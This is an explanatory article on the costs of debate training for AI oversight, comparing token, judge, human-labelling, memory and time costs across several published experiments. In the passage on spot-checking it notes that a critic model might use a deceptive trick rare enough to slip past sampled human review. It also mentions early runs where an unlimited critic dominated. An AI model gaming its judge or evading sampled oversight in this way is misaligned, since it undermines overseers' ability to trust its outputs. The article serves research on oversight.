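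In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, the accuracy of human juries using weighted voting rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. None of the jury formats significantly helped AI judges, and discussion among them could even do harm. On panels of similar AI judges, minorities with the right answer abandoned it more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed on diverse panels, which gives some support for using them.

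## What debate training costs

Debate training costs more than judge-only training because each example contains more text and there is a second player to train. The published experiments range from runs that cost about $250 to one that took four days on graphics processors (GPUs), in which the models learned very little. After training, a developer who uses only the proposer's answers pays nothing extra to run the model.

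### One update, priced

Wells and colleagues give the most detailed estimate, for four-turn debates on MATH problems. The models write six pieces of text per debate (each player's private reasoning and the four visible turns), which total about 4,500 tokens if each reaches the 768-token limit. Before writing each piece, a model reads its instructions and an average of about two earlier pieces, which adds up to about 10,000 tokens across the debate. The training algorithm then processes about 3,500 tokens for the proposer and 4,200 for the critic.

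A single debate costs about half a cent, but each training update requires 512 debates because the algorithm compares eight attempts at each of 64 problems.

| | Tokens per update | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 5 million | $0.12 | $0.60 |
| Writing | 2 million | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| Training | 4 million | $0.36 | $1.44 |

Wells and colleagues estimate that each update costs around $2.50 in total, so a run of 100 updates costs about $250. Comparing four settings with three runs of each costs about $3,000, which they warn is easy to spend overnight. Their first estimates were too low by almost a factor of ten because they forgot to count the eight attempts per problem.

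The same assumptions give a cost per update of about $0.63 for judge-only training, $1.49 for two-turn debate and $2.72 for four-turn debate (slightly above the published figure, which uses rounder numbers). Long debates cost more than their number of turns suggests because the model must reread the earlier turns for each new one. Four-turn debate involves three times as much writing as judge-only training but about eight times as much reading.

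### Larger models and longer reasoning

Wells and colleagues expected a larger or newer model to add another factor of ten. They rented their training from the company Thinking Machines, which retired their Qwen3 model in June 2026. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists the current alternatives, and these are the costs of three of them for the same number of tokens:

| Model | Parameters | One update | 100 updates |
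|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | $9.60 | $960 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 1 trillion | $41 | $4,100 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2.8 trillion | $208 | $20,800 |

Qwen3.6, a newer model of similar size from the same family, costs almost four times as much as the original model did. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano, which has 30 billion parameters like the original, would cost only about $3.70 per update, but Thinking Machines scheduled it for retirement in October. Twelve runs with the largest model would cost about $250,000. A discount for rereading text would lower these figures by at most a fifth.

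The 768-token limit on private reasoning also reduces the compute each debate needs. If each player could reason for 10,000 tokens, which is not unusual for current models on hard mathematics, a debate would contain about 23,000 generated tokens, five times as many as with the limit.

### The judge can cost as much as the debaters

The estimate leaves out the judge, which hardly matters if a small model reads each debate once and gives a short verdict. But in the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the judge voted eight times on every solution, and early in judge-only training each written evaluation ran to about 3,000 words. That is about 24,000 words of judging per solution, whereas critiques in the debate runs had a limit of 150 words or less.

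If a judge wrote that much about each of 512 debates, it would generate roughly 16 million tokens per update. Thinking Machines charges $0.60 per million tokens for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, so the judge would cost nearly $10 per update, about as much as the debaters cost with Qwen3.6.

However, judge-only training needs those votes too. With such a judge, four-turn debate would use about 1.6 times as much compute per update as judge-only training, instead of more than four times as much. Leaving out the critic therefore saves a smaller share of the compute when the judge is more thorough.

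### Why people do not judge every debate

Even an AI judge that writes at length costs far less than a human one. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges took about 11 minutes to judge each three-round debate over a claim about COVID-19. The study paid participants about $16 an hour in its screening round. At that speed and pay, judging the 512 debates in one update would take 94 hours and cost about $1,500. A run of 100 updates would take about 9,400 hours, nearly five years of full-time work, and cost about $150,000, compared with $250 for the debaters in the same run.

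The study collected 448 usable debate sessions in total, fewer than a single training update requires. Judging a difficult mathematical argument would probably take longer, and the people able to do it would expect higher pay.

Waiting for human judges also slows training. Elasky and colleagues describe human labels as "expensive and often offline", meaning that people usually label a fixed set of outputs in advance, but online reinforcement learning requires verdicts on text the model has just written. Even with 512 people judging at once, each update would wait 11 minutes for their verdicts, or 18 hours over 100 updates.

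In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict human verdicts so that it could replace human judges in most debates. They argued that the predictor could be less capable than the debaters, and need less training data, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. Researchers would check the predictor by comparing its verdicts with people's verdicts on the same debates.

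Arnesen and colleagues did roughly this at NYU. They trained their judge on 1,611 transcripts that people had already judged, about as many as Wells and colleagues would use in three updates. That judge then supplied all of the roughly 20,000 verdicts in the two rounds of debate training.

People could still check a random sample of the debates. One per cent of a 100-update run is 512 debates, which would cost about $1,500 to check at the rates above. That is six times what the debaters cost in the cheapest run, but less than a tenth of the cost of a run with the largest model in the table. The sample would reveal a trick that the critic used constantly, but could easily miss one that appeared in only a few debates.

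### Best-of-N can cost more than training

Best-of-N can be expensive even though it leaves the model's weights alone. Gould and colleagues spent about $500 per question on their tree of debates, even at a bulk rate, so their 28 main questions would cost about $14,000 at that price. A whole run by Wells and colleagues cost half as much as one of those questions.

Each question took 52,550 calls at about a cent each, and 95% of them were for rebuttals. A tree with only solutions and critiques would need 2,550 calls, or roughly $25 per question. Adding a fourth turn, with 20 replies to every rebuttal, would add another million calls, or about $10,000 per question. In training, each debate follows a single line of argument, so adding a turn lengthens the debate without multiplying the number of debates.

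Judging the whole tree cost only about $3 per question because the judge answered with a single word. Using one-word answers limited what the experiment could test. A judge that reasoned through eight separate votes on every debate would have written 400,000 evaluations per question.

The price comparison is somewhat unfair to best-of-N, since Sonnet 4.6 is a much stronger and more expensive model than the one Wells and colleagues trained. A finished tree can also be reused for every level of pressure on either player, whereas every new training setting requires another run. Best-of-N is therefore a cost-effective way to compare many levels of pressure in short debates, but a poor way to study long ones.

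### Memory and time on a small budget

Academic groups often run out of GPU memory before they run out of money for tokens. Training a model takes several times as much memory as running it, because the computer must also store a gradient and usually two running averages for every weight it updates. The low-rank adapters used at NYU avoid most of this extra memory use. A typical square matrix in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 rows and columns, or about 16.8 million weights. Instead of updating that matrix, an adapter of rank 128 trains two thin matrices with about 1 million weights in total, a sixteenth as many.

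During supervised fine-tuning, Arnesen and colleagues also processed two examples at a time and added up the gradients from eight such batches before changing the weights. This has the same effect as a batch of 16 but needs less memory. In their group's preliminary work, they had stored each weight in 4 bits so that a model would fit on one A100, a GPU with at most 80 gigabytes of memory. Mixtral's roughly 47 billion weights would take up about 93 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, but about 23 at 4 bits.

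Guan and Hou's 8-billion-parameter version of prover–estimator debate used 200 gigabytes of memory, partly because the prover and estimator had separate weights. They report training on an A100, but a single A100 can't hold that much, so the run must have used several cards or moved some of the data elsewhere.

The run's 120 iterations took four days, or about 48 minutes each. If the prover learned only once every five iterations, as in their general description, it received 24 updates. At that rate, 100 updates, the number in the example run that Wells and colleagues priced, would have taken almost 17 days.

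To save tokens and time, Guan and Hou kept the debates shallow and limited how many subclaims the prover could make. They acknowledge that this prevented them from studying the deep, obfuscated arguments that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed the protocol to handle.

### What a second player adds

Kenton and colleagues don't report prices or processor hours for the DeepMind runs, but they do explain why debate needed more updates than judge-only training to reach its peak. Debate's learning rate was a quarter as high, and only about half of each batch went to solutions.

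Some of the text in these runs served only to produce a reward. Suppose the model samples eight responses at the turn being trained. It writes eight solutions and eight critiques to train the solution turn, or one solution and eight critiques to train the critique turn, and learns only from the eight responses at the turn being trained. On average, it writes 12.5 turns to get eight it can learn from. Adding a rebuttal raises the average to 17. In judge-only training, the model learns from all eight responses it writes.

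As a very rough estimate from these figures, the debaters would write six to twelve times as much as in judge-only training. The lower learning rate alone might mean four times as many updates, or eight times if halving the number of solutions in a batch also halves the progress per update, and each update involves about one and a half times as many turns. The true ratio could easily fall outside this range, because learning does not slow down in exact proportion to the learning rate, and practice as a critic may also help the proposer.

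Using one set of weights for both roles saves memory, but Kenton and colleagues warn that the roles may interfere with each other's learning. Separate weights would avoid this but double the memory needed. Two-player training also makes the software more complicated and reinforcement learning harder to get right. As a result, researchers spend more time and have more failed runs, including the early runs in which the critic had no word limit and dominated the game.

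Some of these costs should fall as the methods mature. Wells and colleagues have already moved to a different training system that lets them run experiments faster and more cheaply.

### Paying for accuracy that lasts

In the DeepMind experiment, debate training took several times the resources and raised peak accuracy by about two percentage points. That gain alone would be a poor return. The better reason to use debate training is that accuracy stayed near its peak, so a developer did not have to know when to stop training.

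Whether debate training is worth the money depends on how much it would cost to test the model regularly during judge-only training and find the point at which to stop. A test of a thousand questions would measure accuracy to within about three percentage points, which is enough to notice a serious decline. Judge-only training with regular tests is better value for competition mathematics, because the correct answers already exist and a program can check the model's answers against them at almost no cost.

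Open-ended work such as research plans has no answer key to reuse, so experts would have to assess new outputs at every test. If each assessment took a day, a single test of a thousand outputs would take one person about four years of work, and ten tests would take about forty. Even twelve times the computing bill could be cheap compared with paying for that much expert time. Where no expert can assess the work, such testing is impossible.

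Kenton and colleagues have shown lasting accuracy only in mathematics, so a developer who relied on debate for research plans would still have to pay for some expert testing.
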